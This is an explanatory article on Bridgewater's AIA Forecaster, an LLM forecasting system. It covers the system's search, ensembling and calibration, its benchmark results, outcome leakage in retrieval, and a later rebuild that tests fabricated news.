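# The AIA Forecaster: how Bridgewater's AI forecasting system searches, combines and calibrates its forecasts

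## How the system turns a question into a probability

The AIA Forecaster is a system of large language models (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT) that estimates the probability of yes/no events, such as whether a central bank will cut its interest rate by a given date. AIA Labs, the artificial intelligence lab of the hedge fund manager Bridgewater Associates, built it. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, November 2025) describes its design and test results. Greg Jensen, Bridgewater's co-chief investment officer, leads the lab. The lab's larger aim, according to Bridgewater's web page *AIA Labs*, is to build an artificial investor that does everything human investors do at least as well as the experts.

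The AIA Forecaster does judgmental forecasting, which means it reasons from material such as news articles to a probability. Statistical forecasting instead fits a mathematical model to tables of numbers. Alur and colleagues give the example of a company that wants to know whether a property will gain value next year. The company can model the price from sales of similar properties. If a newspaper then reports that a nearby building has begun to tilt, a person can easily see that the price will probably suffer, but it is hard to put the article into the model. The AIA Forecaster handles only unconditional yes/no questions, so it does not estimate next month's inflation figure or the chance of one event given another.

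### The Brier score and the question sets

The Brier score measures accuracy as the mean squared difference between forecast probabilities and outcomes, where an outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and 0.8² = 0.64 if it doesn't, while a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. The score penalizes confident mistakes heavily, and forecasters get their best expected score by giving the probability they actually believe.

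Three of the four question sets come from ForecastBench, a public benchmark that compares AI forecasts with those of the general public and of superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (Forecasting Research Institute, July 2026), a post by the benchmark's organisers, describes its two kinds of question. Market questions come from forecasting platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus and often concern one-off events. Dataset questions come from templates that the organisers apply to series of numbers. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) formally defines a dataset question as asking, for each of up to eight later dates, whether a series such as a share price will be above its current value.

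Alur and colleagues ran most of their experiments on FB-7-21, the original ForecastBench set of July 2024, which has 498 questions. One is whether people will widely attribute an infrastructure disaster costing more than $1 billion to an AI cyberattack before 2025. FB-Market is the subset of 76 questions that come from prediction markets, where traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price works as a probability. FB-8-14 is an updated snapshot from August 2025 with 602 questions. The human benchmark on each question is the median answer. On average, about eight superforecasters and 49 members of the public answered each FB-7-21 question.

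The Bridgewater team considered ForecastBench relatively easy and partly irrelevant to economic or policy decisions (some questions concern chess players' ratings). They therefore built MarketLiquid from 322 prediction markets on politics, economics and technology that resolved between 2 April and 23 May 2025. They excluded markets that had been open for less than a week or had fewer than 5,000 contracts traded. They asked each market's question as of five different dates, which gave 1,610 questions in total. For a market open for more than three months, for example, the dates were 90, 60, 30, 7 and 1 days before it closed.

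### From ten forecasts to one

The pipeline is easiest to follow with an example, invented here: will a certain regional airline file for bankruptcy before 31 March?

The system first gives the question to ten forecasting agents, each an independent run of the same language model, by default OpenAI's o3. The team chose o3 over Claude Sonnet 4, which was slightly more accurate, because o3's training data end well before the events in the test questions. Each agent can query an outside search provider and Bridgewater's own collection of news. The search is "agentic", meaning that the agent chooses its own queries and bases each one on the results of earlier ones. It might start with the airline's name, find a large loan, look up its terms, and then check how often airlines with similar debts have failed. Earlier systems mostly used non-agentic search, in which the model writes a few queries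 all at once and a fixed procedure returns the results. At the end, each agent returns a probability and its written reasoning.

The ten agents can give very different forecasts even though they are copies of one model. One run misses a key article, another uses the wrong base rate (the frequency of similar events in the past), and the model's output is partly random. Suppose the airline forecasts are 0.30, 0.30, 0.35, 0.35, 0.40, 0.40, 0.40, 0.45, 0.70 and 0.75. Their average is 0.44.

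An eleventh agent, the supervisor, then reviews the reasoning of all ten. It lists the points on which they disagree and runs its own searches to settle them. It is not asked simply to merge the forecasts, because Alur and colleagues found that a model given that task puts too much weight on outliers and does worse than the plain average. In the airline case, the two agents with high forecasts assume that the loan falls due in February, but the supervisor finds that it is due in February of the following year. The other eight forecasts average 0.37, but the supervisor can choose a different number. It proposes 0.33, having also found a report of new credit from the airline's bank.

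The supervisor also rates its confidence that the proposed change goes in the right direction as high, medium or low. This rating is separate from the probability of bankruptcy. The proposal replaces the average only if confidence is high. Otherwise the system keeps the average of 0.44, which still reflects the misdated loan.

The last step is a fixed formula that moves the number away from 50%. Language models tend to hedge: where the evidence warrants something like 0.85, they may answer 0.6. The correction works on log odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), a scale on which 50% is zero and certainty is infinitely far away. The system multiplies the log odds by the square root of 3, about 1.73, and converts the result back to a probability:

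final probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−√3 · ln(p/(1 − p))))

Statisticians call this kind of correction Platt scaling. The team took the value √3 from earlier theoretical work to avoid tuning it to their own test questions. The correction changes the airline forecast as follows:

| | Supervisor has high confidence | Supervisor has medium or low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the ten agents | 0.44 | 0.44 |
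| Supervisor's proposal | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Number the system keeps | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| Its log odds | −0.71 | −0.24 |
| Log odds times √3 | −1.23 | −0.42 |
| Final probability | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| Brier score if the airline survives | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Brier score if it files for bankruptcy | 0.60 | 0.36 |

The final formula moves the probability further from 50% without adding any information about the airline. This assumes that the probability was on the correct side of 50% but too close to it. When that assumption is wrong, the score gets worse. If the airline went bankrupt, the uncorrected 0.33 would score 0.45, while the corrected probability would score 0.60.

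### The headline scores

| Forecaster | FB-7-21 | FB-8-14 | FB-Market | MarketLiquid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIA Forecaster | 0.1076 | 0.1099 | 0.0753 | 0.1258 |
| Superforecasters (median) | 0.1110 | 0.1152 | 0.0740 | – |
| General public (median) | 0.1451 | 0.1510 | 0.1035 | – |
| Best earlier AI system on ForecastBench | 0.133 | 0.145 | 0.107 | – |
| o3 alone | 0.1221 | 0.1262 | 0.1096 | 0.1324 |
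| Market price | – | – | 0.0965 | 0.1106 |

The clearest result is the pipeline's gain over o3, its base model. On FB-7-21, the pipeline improves the score from 0.1221 to 0.1076, a difference that would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.0025). The gain on MarketLiquid is smaller, from 0.1324 to 0.1258, and the team gives no p-value for it because it tested each forecaster there only against the market.

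Alur and colleagues call the system "statistically indistinguishable" from superforecasters, based on a bootstrap test. They took the difference between the two Brier scores on each question, shifted the differences so that their mean was zero, and drew 10,000 random resamples to estimate how often chance alone would produce a mean difference as large as the real one. The p-value is 0.15 on FB-7-21, where the system is slightly ahead, and 0.43 on FB-Market, where it is slightly behind. A p-value above the usual threshold of 0.05 means only that the test did not find a difference, which can happen because the sample is small or noisy. On FB-Market, the market price trails the superforecasters by about 0.02, a large gap by the standards of this table, yet it also counts as indistinguishable from them (p = 0.07). On MarketLiquid, the system's deficit against the market has a p-value of 0.057,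 but there the team reasonably writes that the system trails.

To support a claim of equality, researchers would choose in advance a margin too small to matter and show that the whole confidence interval for the gap lies inside it. Alur and colleagues did not do this, and they do not state whether their p-values are one-sided. If they are, a rough normal approximation puts the true gap on FB-7-21 between 0.003 in the superforecasters' favour and 0.010 in the system's. That range is fairly narrow, given that the best earlier AI system trailed the superforecasters by 0.022. On FB-Market, the same calculation gives a range of about 0.015 in either direction, so the results on its 76 questions are weak evidence about who is better. Both ranges are somewhat too narrow because the test treats the system's forecasts as fixed, although a second run of the same agents would give different numbers.

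The agents could see the market price for FB-Market questions, and the system scored 0.075 with it and 0.085 without it. This was not an unfair advantage, because the superforecasters saw prices too, as Dominus (2026) notes in *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's data. But the score does not measure how well the system forecasts when no market exists. Alur and colleagues also state that every event resolved between July 2024 and June 2025, while their own table lists resolution dates as late as 2050. Dominus counts only 57 resolved market questions from the July 2024 round as of August 2026, fewer than the 76 that were scored. The two counts may follow different rules, but if they do not, some of the 76 scores are based on something other than a final outcome.

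On MarketLiquid, the market is more accurate than the system, but a weighted average of the two is more accurate than either. Alur and colleagues chose the weights that gave the lowest Brier score, which were 0.67 for the market price and 0.33 for the system. If the market price is 0.60 and the system's forecast is 0.30, the average is 0.50. On questions left out of the fit, the average has a Brier score of 0.106. The 95% interval for the system's weight runs from 0.12 to 0.47, which excludes zero and suggests that the system's forecasts contain information the price doesn't reflect. I think this evidence is weaker than a sample of 1,610 questions would seem to imply.

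The five questions from each market share one outcome, so the sample is closer to 322 independent cases, and the team does not mention resampling by market. On FB-Market, where the system had already taken the price into account, the weights reverse, with 0.87 on the system. The mix scores 0.079 there, worse than the system alone.

### What the technical report leaves out

The published description is not detailed enough for an outsider to rebuild the system exactly. Alur and colleagues include the prompts for rewording market questions and checking for leaked outcomes, but not those for the forecasting agents or the supervisor. They identify the search providers only as Search-A and Search-B. They do not report the cost per forecast or any limit on the number of searches by an agent or the supervisor. For MarketLiquid, they do not state whether the agents saw the market price.

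The confidence rule appears only in section 7.2, on ensembling, which explains that medium- and low-confidence proposals do not count. The overview of the pipeline omits the rule and shows the supervisor's forecast going straight to the final correction. A system built from the overview alone would answer 0.23 on the airline question whatever the supervisor's confidence. The team also does not report how often the supervisor declares high confidence, so readers cannot tell on how many questions the supervisor changes the forecast.

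These gaps affect later work. Murphy tried the supervisor method in another system and understood the supervisor to receive the agents' reasoning but not their probabilities. The notation in the paper's overview fits that reading, but section 7.2 describes giving the supervisor ten forecasts. For *When Should Forecasting Agents Reason?*, Wang (2026) built a simplified imitation of the system and warned that its scores don't measure the original's performance, partly because the full prompts, search tools and calibration details were not all available.

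### Where AI systems stand on ForecastBench now

The best AI systems have drawn level with the superforecasters of 2024 on the live leaderboard. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute listed systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind as statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, with one-sided p-values between 0.14 and 0.41. The leaderboard uses the Brier Index, 100 × (1 − √Brier score), adjusted for the difficulty of the questions. Always saying 50% earns 50, and perfect foresight earns 100. Early that month the superforecasters still ranked first overall with 69.3, according to *AI reaches human superforecaster range*, a post by Lightning Rod, which makes a competing system. Cassi had passed them on market questions, and by 11 August it led by 76.6 to 75.6 in figures collected by Dominus. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' work, objects in *Not So Fast*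 (July 2026) that the human scores date from a single round in 2024, in which people worked largely alone and with little updating, and that AI systems may be copying market prices. Dominus found some support for the objection about copying. After correcting for the number of tests, none of the 527 entries he tested demonstrably beat the market price it was shown, and neither did the superforecasters. The institute has announced a new human round for autumn 2026. In November, Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans on traditional questions. On the separate Metaculus contest, Wilson (2026) reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* a human lead too small to be significant (p = 0.935). The institute's July post did not mention the AIA Forecaster. Bridgewater's scores come from its own runs on past questions, without the leaderboard's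 difficulty adjustment, so they do not show how the system would rank among the current entries.

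## Evidence on search: past questions, leaked outcomes and live markets

Two studies from 2024 found no clear benefit from giving language models access to news when forecasting. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested 17 models on the benchmark's first questions. In some runs, the model wrote queries for a news service, and a fixed pipeline filtered and summarised the articles. News usually made the forecasts worse. On the full question set for AI systems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's Brier score rose from 0.123 to 0.143, GPT-4o's from 0.128 to 0.137 and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 0.134 to 0.139. On the smaller set that people also answered, GPT-4o did slightly better with news (0.133, against 0.137 without).

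In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024) tested twelve models on 31 questions from a live Metaculus tournament. GPT-4 did slightly worse with Bing search (0.16) than without it (0.15). Google's PaLM 2 improved from 0.23 on its own to 0.19 in the Bard chatbot, which had internet access. The team concluded that it had no evidence for or against an effect of internet access, and 31 questions could hardly support a stronger conclusion. Alur and colleagues therefore overstate the evidence when they write that earlier work suggests "search does not affect LLM forecasting performance".

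Alur and colleagues offer two explanations for the earlier results and tested both. One is that the search pipelines were weak. The other is that Karger and colleagues' best runs included the current market price in the prompt, which already summarises much of the news.

### Agentic search and the choice of provider

For the first test, they ran the agents on FB-7-21 without the supervisor or the final correction and varied only the search. They tried agentic search and a non-agentic search limited to three queries, each with both search providers.

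| | Search-B | Search-A |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 0.1230 | 0.1230 |
| Non-agentic search | 0.1217 | 0.1174 |
| Agentic search | 0.1182 | 0.1140 |

Agentic search improved the score by about 0.003 with either provider. Changing from Search-B to Search-A improved it by about 0.004 with either method, so the provider mattered slightly more than the agentic method. Alur and colleagues suspect that Search-B's web pages contain little relevant text, while Search-A answers the query directly. The weakest combination improved on no search by only 0.001, which fits the earlier results. Alur and colleagues attribute the best score to Search-A together with Bridgewater's own news collection, but they don't specify whether the other runs could use that collection, so it may explain part of the difference.

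The team calls the advantage of agentic search significant but gives no p-values or intervals for this table. The 498 items also come from only 200 questions, because Karger and colleagues scored dataset questions at several dates. As a rough guide to precision, Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues report in *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* that their newer benchmark, BTF-2, a set of 1,417 questions from the forecasting company FutureSearch, can detect differences of 0.004. If precision grows with the square root of the number of questions, 498 independent questions could detect differences of about 0.007. By that standard, the full gain of 0.009 from no search to the best search is probably more than noise. The steps of 0.003 and 0.004 are less certain, although each appears twice at nearly the same size, which makes noise a less likely explanation.

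BTF-2 also gives a cleaner test of how much an agent gains by doing its own research. FutureSearch saved about 10,000 web pages for each question, and the agents search this frozen copy instead of the live web. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.131 with its own research, the best (lowest) score of the four agents tested. When Liptay and colleagues instead gave it research summaries prepared earlier, without search, its score worsened to 0.153. Gemini 3.1 Pro barely changed (0.143 with its own research, 0.141 with the summaries), and the scores of GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20 changed by no more than 0.005. Opus's lead therefore came from its research, since Gemini scored better when both had the same summaries.

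Given a longer prompt with forecasting advice, Gemini then scored 0.129 using the supplied summaries, about level with Opus doing its own research. Controlling the search seems to help some models a great deal and others hardly at all. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) similarly warn in their survey, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, that greater agency is not in itself evidence of higher accuracy.

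The provider result has less support from later work. In May 2026, Metaculus published a review of 11 analyses, one of which compared search providers over three seasons of Metaculus's forecasting tournaments for bots. No provider had a consistent or statistically significant advantage, and the leader changed from season to season. Bots that used more research sources tended to score better in autumn 2025 (a correlation of 0.42 among 39 bots), but this could be because their builders were more careful. Each season has only a few hundred questions, so a difference as small as the one between Search-A and Search-B could easily go undetected. The review recommends agentic search, but it relies partly on Alur and colleagues' own experiments, so it is not independent confirmation.

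### Market prices in the prompt

The second test used the 76 questions in FB-Market. Alur and colleagues ran the forecaster with and without search, and with and without the market price. In the runs without the price, they blocked the main prediction market sites so the agents could not look it up.

| Information available | Brier score |
|---|---|
| No search, no price | 0.116 |
| No search, price in the prompt | 0.103 |
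| Market price alone, without a model | 0.096 |
| Agentic search, no price | 0.085 |
| Agentic search, price in the prompt | 0.075 |

A model that is given the market price but can't search does worse than the price itself. Karger and colleagues' best AI system, which also had the price in its prompt, scored 0.107 on these questions, again worse than the price. With agentic search, the forecaster beats the price even without being given it.

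Good search helps almost as much with the market price as without it, improving the score by 0.028 with the price and 0.031 without. These numbers support a weaker claim than the one Alur and colleagues make, which is that prices strongly reduce the effect of search because adding the price closes 42% of the gap between no search and agentic search. Poor search could still add nothing to the price if it finds only headlines that traders have already read. Weak search is therefore the more important of the two explanations.

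The scoring rules may also have favoured market prices. For market questions that had not yet resolved, Karger and colleagues scored forecasts against the platform's latest crowd forecast. A model that repeats today's price does well when it is scored against a later price. Alur and colleagues do not state whether they used this rule for any of the 76 questions. The superforecasters' score on the set is 0.074 in both papers, which suggests that both used the same scoring, but the public's score differs (0.089 and 0.1035).

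### How outcomes leak

Alur and colleagues ran both of these tests on questions about the past, where a search may return the outcome itself. They call the resulting inflated accuracy "foreknowledge bias". Xu and colleagues distinguish leaks through retrieved material from leaks through training data. Training data are the smaller worry for o3. Alur and colleagues give two different dates for its knowledge cutoff, October 2023 and May 2024, but both precede the test questions.

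Retrieval is harder to control because a search provider can exclude pages first published after a given date, but often returns the remaining pages as they read today. Alur and colleagues asked Search-A about shares in the fashion company Tapestry, with a cutoff of 21 July 2024. The answer included a price of about $108.72 from 23 July 2025, taken from a live price display on TipRanks. That price would have been a strong hint for an agent forecasting whether the shares would rise after July 2024. Other pages that publishers keep updating, such as Wikipedia biographies, cause the same problem. The team blocked ten pages that often leaked later information, including share-price histories, weather records and entries on chess players.

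Both leaks that the team describes in detail came through Search-A, the provider with the better scores. Alur and colleagues do not give separate leak rates for the two providers, so part of Search-A's advantage could come from leaked outcomes. The Metaculus comparisons would not show such an advantage because they used live questions.

El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, measured how often search engines' date filters fail. They took about 390 resolved Metaculus questions, retrieved roughly 100 pages for each through Google and somewhat fewer through DuckDuckGo, and had a language model rate each page for leaks. At least one page directly revealed the answer for 41% of questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo.

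Some of the leaks are hard to spot. For a question about North Korean missile tests, Google returned a 2016 article that didn't reveal the outcome, but a box of related stories on the page mentioned a launch in December 2023. Another page was marked as last updated in 2020 but described Finland joining NATO in 2023. Omissions can also leak outcomes. If a timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran runs to 2025 without mentioning a war, a model can infer the answer to a question about war by 2024.

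El Lahib and colleagues then tested how much such pages help. They chose 93 questions from 2025 with at least one page that revealed the answer, and gave different sets of pages to gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. It scored 0.244 without any pages, 0.242 with only clean ones, and 0.108 with the pages that leaked most. An average of fewer than five pages per question produced the whole improvement. Clean pages made almost no difference, but this is weaker evidence about search in general, because the model could not choose its own queries and the team had selected questions whose answers leaked.

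### The audit of search results

Alur and colleagues used a language model as a judge to look for foreknowledge in their own search results. They then checked 502 of its decisions by hand:

| | Leak | No leak |
|---|---|---|
| Judge flagged the result | 16 | 65 |
| Judge cleared the result | 9 | 412 |

Four out of five of the judge's flags were false alarms. The team describes the judge as a high-recall detector, meaning one that misses few leaks, but it missed 9 of the 25 leaks in this sample. Its instructions require clear evidence that the forecaster knew the outcome, so it may also miss partial hints that El Lahib and colleagues would count as leaks.

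To estimate the overall leak rate, the team used the full set of 4,411 search results, of which the judge had flagged 236. If 16 of every 81 flags are correct, about 47 of the flagged results were real leaks. The team then assumed that the judge misses 9 leaks for every 16 it catches, as in the audit, which adds about 26. The total of about 73 leaks is 1.65% of all results.

The last step is doubtful because flagged results made up 16% of the audit but only 5.35% of the full set, so the audit underrepresented cleared results and the leaks missed among them. This reference corrects for that by applying the miss rate among the audited cleared results to all cleared results. The judge wrongly cleared 9 of the 421 cleared results in the audit, or 2.1%. At that rate, about 89 of all 4,175 cleared results would be missed leaks. Adding the 47 leaks the judge caught brings the leak rate to about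 3%. This estimate assumes that the audited cleared results were a random sample of all cleared results, which the team does not explicitly state. Because the estimate is based on only nine missed leaks, anything from about 2% to 5% is plausible.

Even if few search results leak the outcome, leaks can affect many questions. Suppose ten agents each read two results, and each result has an independent 3% chance of containing a leak. The chance that at least one agent sees a leak is then 1 − 0.97²⁰, or about 46%. Real leaks cluster on certain questions, which lowers this figure, but agents usually read more than two results, which raises it.

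Alur and colleagues checked the effect of leaks in two ways, again without the supervisor or the final correction. The score was 0.1159 before either check. It rose to 0.1161 when they removed every flagged response, and to 0.1166 when they replaced the forecast with 50% on every question that had at least five flags. They call the second check the worst case, but it leaves questions with one to four flags unchanged. It also seems to have affected very few questions. Replacing a forecast of average accuracy with 50% raises the score on that question by about 0.13, so a rise of 0.0007 in the average over 498 questions corresponds to only about three replacements.

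Neither check can catch a leak that the judge did not flag, and by the corrected estimate the judge missed about two-thirds of leaks. If search fully revealed the outcome on 36 questions, or 7% of FB-7-21, that alone could produce the whole gain from search, an improvement from 0.1230 to 0.1140. The true effect of leaks is probably smaller, since a leak that reaches one agent in ten moves the average only a little, but the audit can't rule out that leaks account for part of the gain.

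### The score that the team rejected

Alur and colleagues' test of different base models shows how misleading leaks can be. On MarketLiquid, without the supervisor, o3 scored 0.1242, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.1195, and OSS-120b, which El Lahib and colleagues later used, scored 0.1076. Taken at face value, that score would make OSS-120b the best model in the test and more accurate than the market price, which scored 0.1106.

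Alur and colleagues found that 17% of the model's news queries had leaked information about the event, affecting 57% of the questions. They called the result a mirage and rejected it.

The leak rate evidently depends on the model as well as the search provider, perhaps because an agentic model writes its own queries. So a low rate for o3 on one set of questions doesn't guarantee a low rate for another model or another set. Alur and colleagues report their two robustness checks only for ForecastBench, and they give no leak rate for o3 on MarketLiquid. They caught the problem because they were suspicious of a score that beat the market. They might have mistaken a leak that improved a score by 0.005 for ordinary progress.

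### The live test of August 2025

The strongest evidence against these doubts is a test on markets that were still open, where no search could return the outcome. Every night from 15 to 21 August 2025, Alur and colleagues drew 250 questions at random from about 1,500 open markets that passed the filters for MarketLiquid. They ran the system with and without search, hiding market prices and blocking the main prediction market sites in both cases.

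By 26 August, 64 of the markets had closed. The system scored 0.1002 on them with search and 0.3609 without it, while the market price scored 0.1111. The lead over the market is too small to mean much with 64 questions, as the team acknowledges. The gap between search and no search is harder to attribute to chance. Even if that gap varied from question to question as much as the Brier score allows, an average of 0.26 would be about two standard errors from zero, and the actual variation is almost certainly smaller. This assumes that the 64 markets were independent, but several may have concerned related events.

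The selection of markets probably widened the gap. The comparison includes only markets that closed within eleven days of the first forecasts, and recent news matters most when an outcome is near. A market on whether something will happen by a certain date can also close early because the event has happened. A model without news will tend to predict no change, and so give such events a low probability. That would help explain why the system without search did worse than a constant forecast of 50%. The final correction, which moves forecasts away from 50%, would have enlarged these errors. Search could help much less on questions that take months to resolve.

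The live test also compares only search with no search. It can't confirm that agentic search beats non-agentic search, or that Search-A beats Search-B, so those findings still depend on past questions.

For the markets that remained open, Alur and colleagues measured the squared difference between each forecast and the market price. Across 1,750 forecasts, it averaged 0.0522 with search and 0.0910 without. Taking square roots gives typical differences of about 23 and 30 percentage points. Search brought the system closer to the market, but the two still disagreed widely on many questions. The averages look like Brier scores, but they measure agreement with traders rather than accuracy, so a forecast that was better than the market price would still be penalised for differing from it.

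## Evidence on combining forecasts: averaging, the supervisor and a later rebuild

The search experiments on FB-7-21 used the plain average of the ten agents' forecasts, without the supervisor. Alur and colleagues compared three kinds of supervisor with this average. Two did worse, and the third, which the AIA Forecaster uses, did slightly better, but the difference could be due to chance.

### Why averaging helps

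Runs of the same model differ because each makes different searches. Murphy describes five runs of Gemini 3.1 Pro on whether the website WorldAtlas would show the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. One run found that the site uses static map images, which can take years to change, and gave a probability of 0.28. The other four missed this, and the average of all five was 0.57. The name did not appear in time.

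The average has a squared error of 0.57² = 0.32, while the squared errors of the five runs average about 0.36. So the average beats a typical run, although the best run did far better than either (0.08). The same holds whenever runs differ, whatever the outcome. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, state the exact rule, which goes back to a 1994 paper on neural networks:

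average squared error of the runs = squared error of their mean + variance of the runs

This follows from writing each run's error as the run's difference from the mean plus the mean's difference from the outcome, then squaring that sum and averaging over the runs. The cross term disappears because the differences from the mean add up to zero. In the airline example, the ten forecasts have a variance of 0.022. If the airline survives, their Brier scores average 0.216, while their mean forecast has a Brier score of 0.194.

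Alur and colleagues justify averaging with a related inequality, but they average over the possible outcomes as well as the forecasts. The improvement they derive therefore includes the randomness of the event itself, which combining forecasts cannot remove.

On FB-7-21, one randomly chosen run per question scores 0.1182, and the mean of ten runs scores 0.1140. By the identity, the difference of 0.0042 is the average variance of the runs' forecasts. Its square root is about 0.065, so a run's forecast typically differs from the mean by about 6.5 percentage points.

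The identity also explains why extra runs soon add little. If the runs are independent, averaging five captures 80% of the possible gain and averaging ten captures 90%. For FB-7-21, this implies a score of about 0.1145 with five runs, 0.1138 with fifteen and 0.1135 with an unlimited number. Alur and colleagues found the same pattern on MarketLiquid, where they sampled from 50 forecasts per question. The score improved sharply up to five runs and only modestly between five and fifteen. They chose ten runs as a cautious standard.

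The type of average hardly matters when combining the ten forecasts. The median scores 0.1138, and the trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest, scores 0.1142. It matters much more for the general public, whose median answer scored 0.145 on these questions and whose mean answer scored 0.159, presumably because some people gave answers far from the rest.

A newer model gained more from averaging. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.1 with web search ten times on ForecastBench questions from May to July 2026. The mean forecast scored 0.1417, against 0.1517 for a single run. That gain is more than twice the gain on FB-7-21 and implies a spread of about 10 points between runs.

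Averaging removes less error when an agent's forecasts vary less from run to run. Murphy had each agent keep a running summary of its evidence and a current probability. On market questions, this cut the typical spread between runs of Gemini 3.1 Pro from 9.4 points to 3.0 and improved accuracy. With GPT-5.4, the spread rose slightly and accuracy did not improve.

Averaging can't correct an error that most of the runs share. In the WorldAtlas case, four of the five runs missed the decisive fact, so the mean mostly reflected their mistake. A supervisor that reads all the reasoning could, in principle, spot the fact and use it.

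### The three supervisors

Alur and colleagues gave each supervisor the ten agents' forecasts on FB-7-21. The picking supervisor had to choose one of the ten as its answer. The reasoning supervisor could give any probability but could not search. Halawi and colleagues had proposed this method in 2024. The searching supervisor was the one the AIA Forecaster uses, including its confidence rule.

| Method | Brier score on FB-7-21 |
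|---|---|
| Searching supervisor | 0.1125 |
| Median of ten runs | 0.1138 |
| Mean of ten runs | 0.1140 |
| Trimmed mean of ten runs | 0.1142 |
| Reasoning supervisor | 0.1168 |
| One random run (averaging test) | 0.1182 |
| Picking supervisor | 0.1191 |
| One random run (supervisor test) | 0.1199 |

The picking supervisor always returns the forecast from a single run, so it loses the benefit of averaging. It could make up for this only by picking the better runs, but it scores barely better than a random choice in the same test.

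The reasoning supervisor could have reproduced the mean but did worse than it by 0.0028. Alur and colleagues blame its tendency to overweight outliers, though they don't report how often this happened. It is hard to tell from the arguments alone which outliers deserve attention. In the airline example, the two high forecasts were based on a misread loan date, while the outlier in the WorldAtlas case was based on the fact that mattered. A search can check facts like the loan's date or the website's design.

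Yuan and colleagues also found no advantage for an untrained model that combines forecasts without searching. They gave GPT-5.1 the forecasts and reasoning for a question and several logically related ones, such as its opposite. Its revised forecasts improved on a single run by 5.8%, slightly less than the 6.6% from averaging ten runs. In another set-up, GPT-5.1 received the forecasts and had to make them logically consistent, and the score got 4.0% worse. (Bridgewater has since trained a smaller model for this job.)

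Only the searching supervisor could fall back on the mean forecast when it wasn't highly confident. A supervisor that always did so would score 0.1140, better than the other two supervisors. The fallback could therefore account for 0.0028 of the searching supervisor's 0.0043 lead over the reasoning one. Alur and colleagues did not test the reasoning supervisor with the fallback or the searching supervisor without it, so they can't separate the effect of search from that of the fallback.

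The confidence rule limits the damage from supervisor errors because the mean is kept when the supervisor is uncertain. But the rule depends on how well the supervisor's confidence matches its accuracy, since a confident mistake replaces the mean completely. Murphy's version of the searching supervisor did worse than the plain mean in preliminary tests on ForecastBench. Murphy gives no scores and does not mention a confidence rule, so that version may not have had one.

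### How much the supervisor adds

The searching supervisor improves on the mean forecast's score by 0.0015, and Alur and colleagues report no significance test for this gain. They list the supervisors next to the single-run score of 0.1199. The searching supervisor improves on that score by 0.0074, but most of this improvement comes from averaging.

An average gain of 0.0015 over 498 questions is a total reduction of about 0.75 in squared error. Moving one forecast from 0.50 to 0.05 for an event that doesn't happen saves about 0.25, so three such corrections could produce the whole gain. The gain could still have been statistically significant in a paired test if the supervisor made many small improvements and few mistakes.

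Other scores in the paper vary by as much as this gain. Alur and colleagues describe the single-run baseline as the same in both tests, but it scores 0.1182 in the averaging test and 0.1199 in the supervisor test. Random choice of runs can explain the difference, because with a spread of 6.5 points, picking a different run for each question would typically shift the score by about 0.002.

A larger discrepancy is that the paper's checks for leaked outcomes started from a score of 0.1159, for a system without the supervisor or the final correction, while the mean of ten runs scored 0.1140 with what seems to be the same set-up. By the same rough calculation, two separate batches of ten runs would typically differ by about 0.001, so the set-ups may have differed. If the supervisor worked from a different batch than the one that scored 0.1140, part of its gain could come from the difference between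 batches.

On MarketLiquid, the supervisor's apparent effect goes the other way. In the comparison of base models, o3 without the supervisor scored 0.1242, while the full system scored 0.1258. Alur and colleagues describe the first set-up as the usual pipeline without the supervisor, but they don't compare the two scores themselves. The gap of 0.0016 may be noise, since the gap between o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 on the same questions was three times as large and had a p-value of 0.16. The set-ups may also have differed in ways the paper doesn't mention. Still, these scores give no sign that the supervisor helps on MarketLiquid, the larger of the two question sets.

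The published results imply that the searching supervisor replaced the mean of the ten forecasts on at least 3.8% of questions, or about 19 of 498. On those questions it beat all ten forecasts, which their mean can never do because an outcome is always 0 or 1. The full number could be much higher, because this count leaves out changes that made the forecast worse and improvements that fell short of the best run. Alur and colleagues also report that the supervisor matched the three best runs on 33.9% of questions, but they don't report the same figure for the mean.

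### The rebuild by Zhang and Stadie

In a later study, *One Fabrication Is Enough*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) rebuilt the AIA Forecaster from its published description and examined how the supervisor handled questions where some of the news was false. Stadie was also one of the original technical report's two lead authors, so this is not a fully independent test.

The rebuild has ten agents, each of which can run up to six searches, and each search returns five passages. The supervisor can run three more searches and follows the original confidence rule. The √3 correction applies only to the yes/no questions. Before their first run, Zhang and Stadie set the parameters that the original description leaves open. They mainly used Gemini 3.7 Flash, GPT-5.6 and GLM-5.3 Flash in place of o3.

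The rebuild's largest omission is live web search. Its agents search a fixed archive of about 3,000 to 4,500 news passages, which prevents leaked outcomes but is far smaller than the web. Bridgewater did not publish its system's costs, but the rebuild provides a rough estimate. It cost about $0.26 per forecast on stock questions, compared with $0.003 for a simple forecaster that retrieves five passages once.

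Zhang and Stadie tested how a fabricated news article changes the forecasts. When the article was in the archive for 60 stock questions, at least one of the ten agents found it in 88% of runs and the supervisor saw it in 78%, while the simple forecaster found it in 17%. Ten agents with different queries will find most of what an archive holds on a question, true or false.

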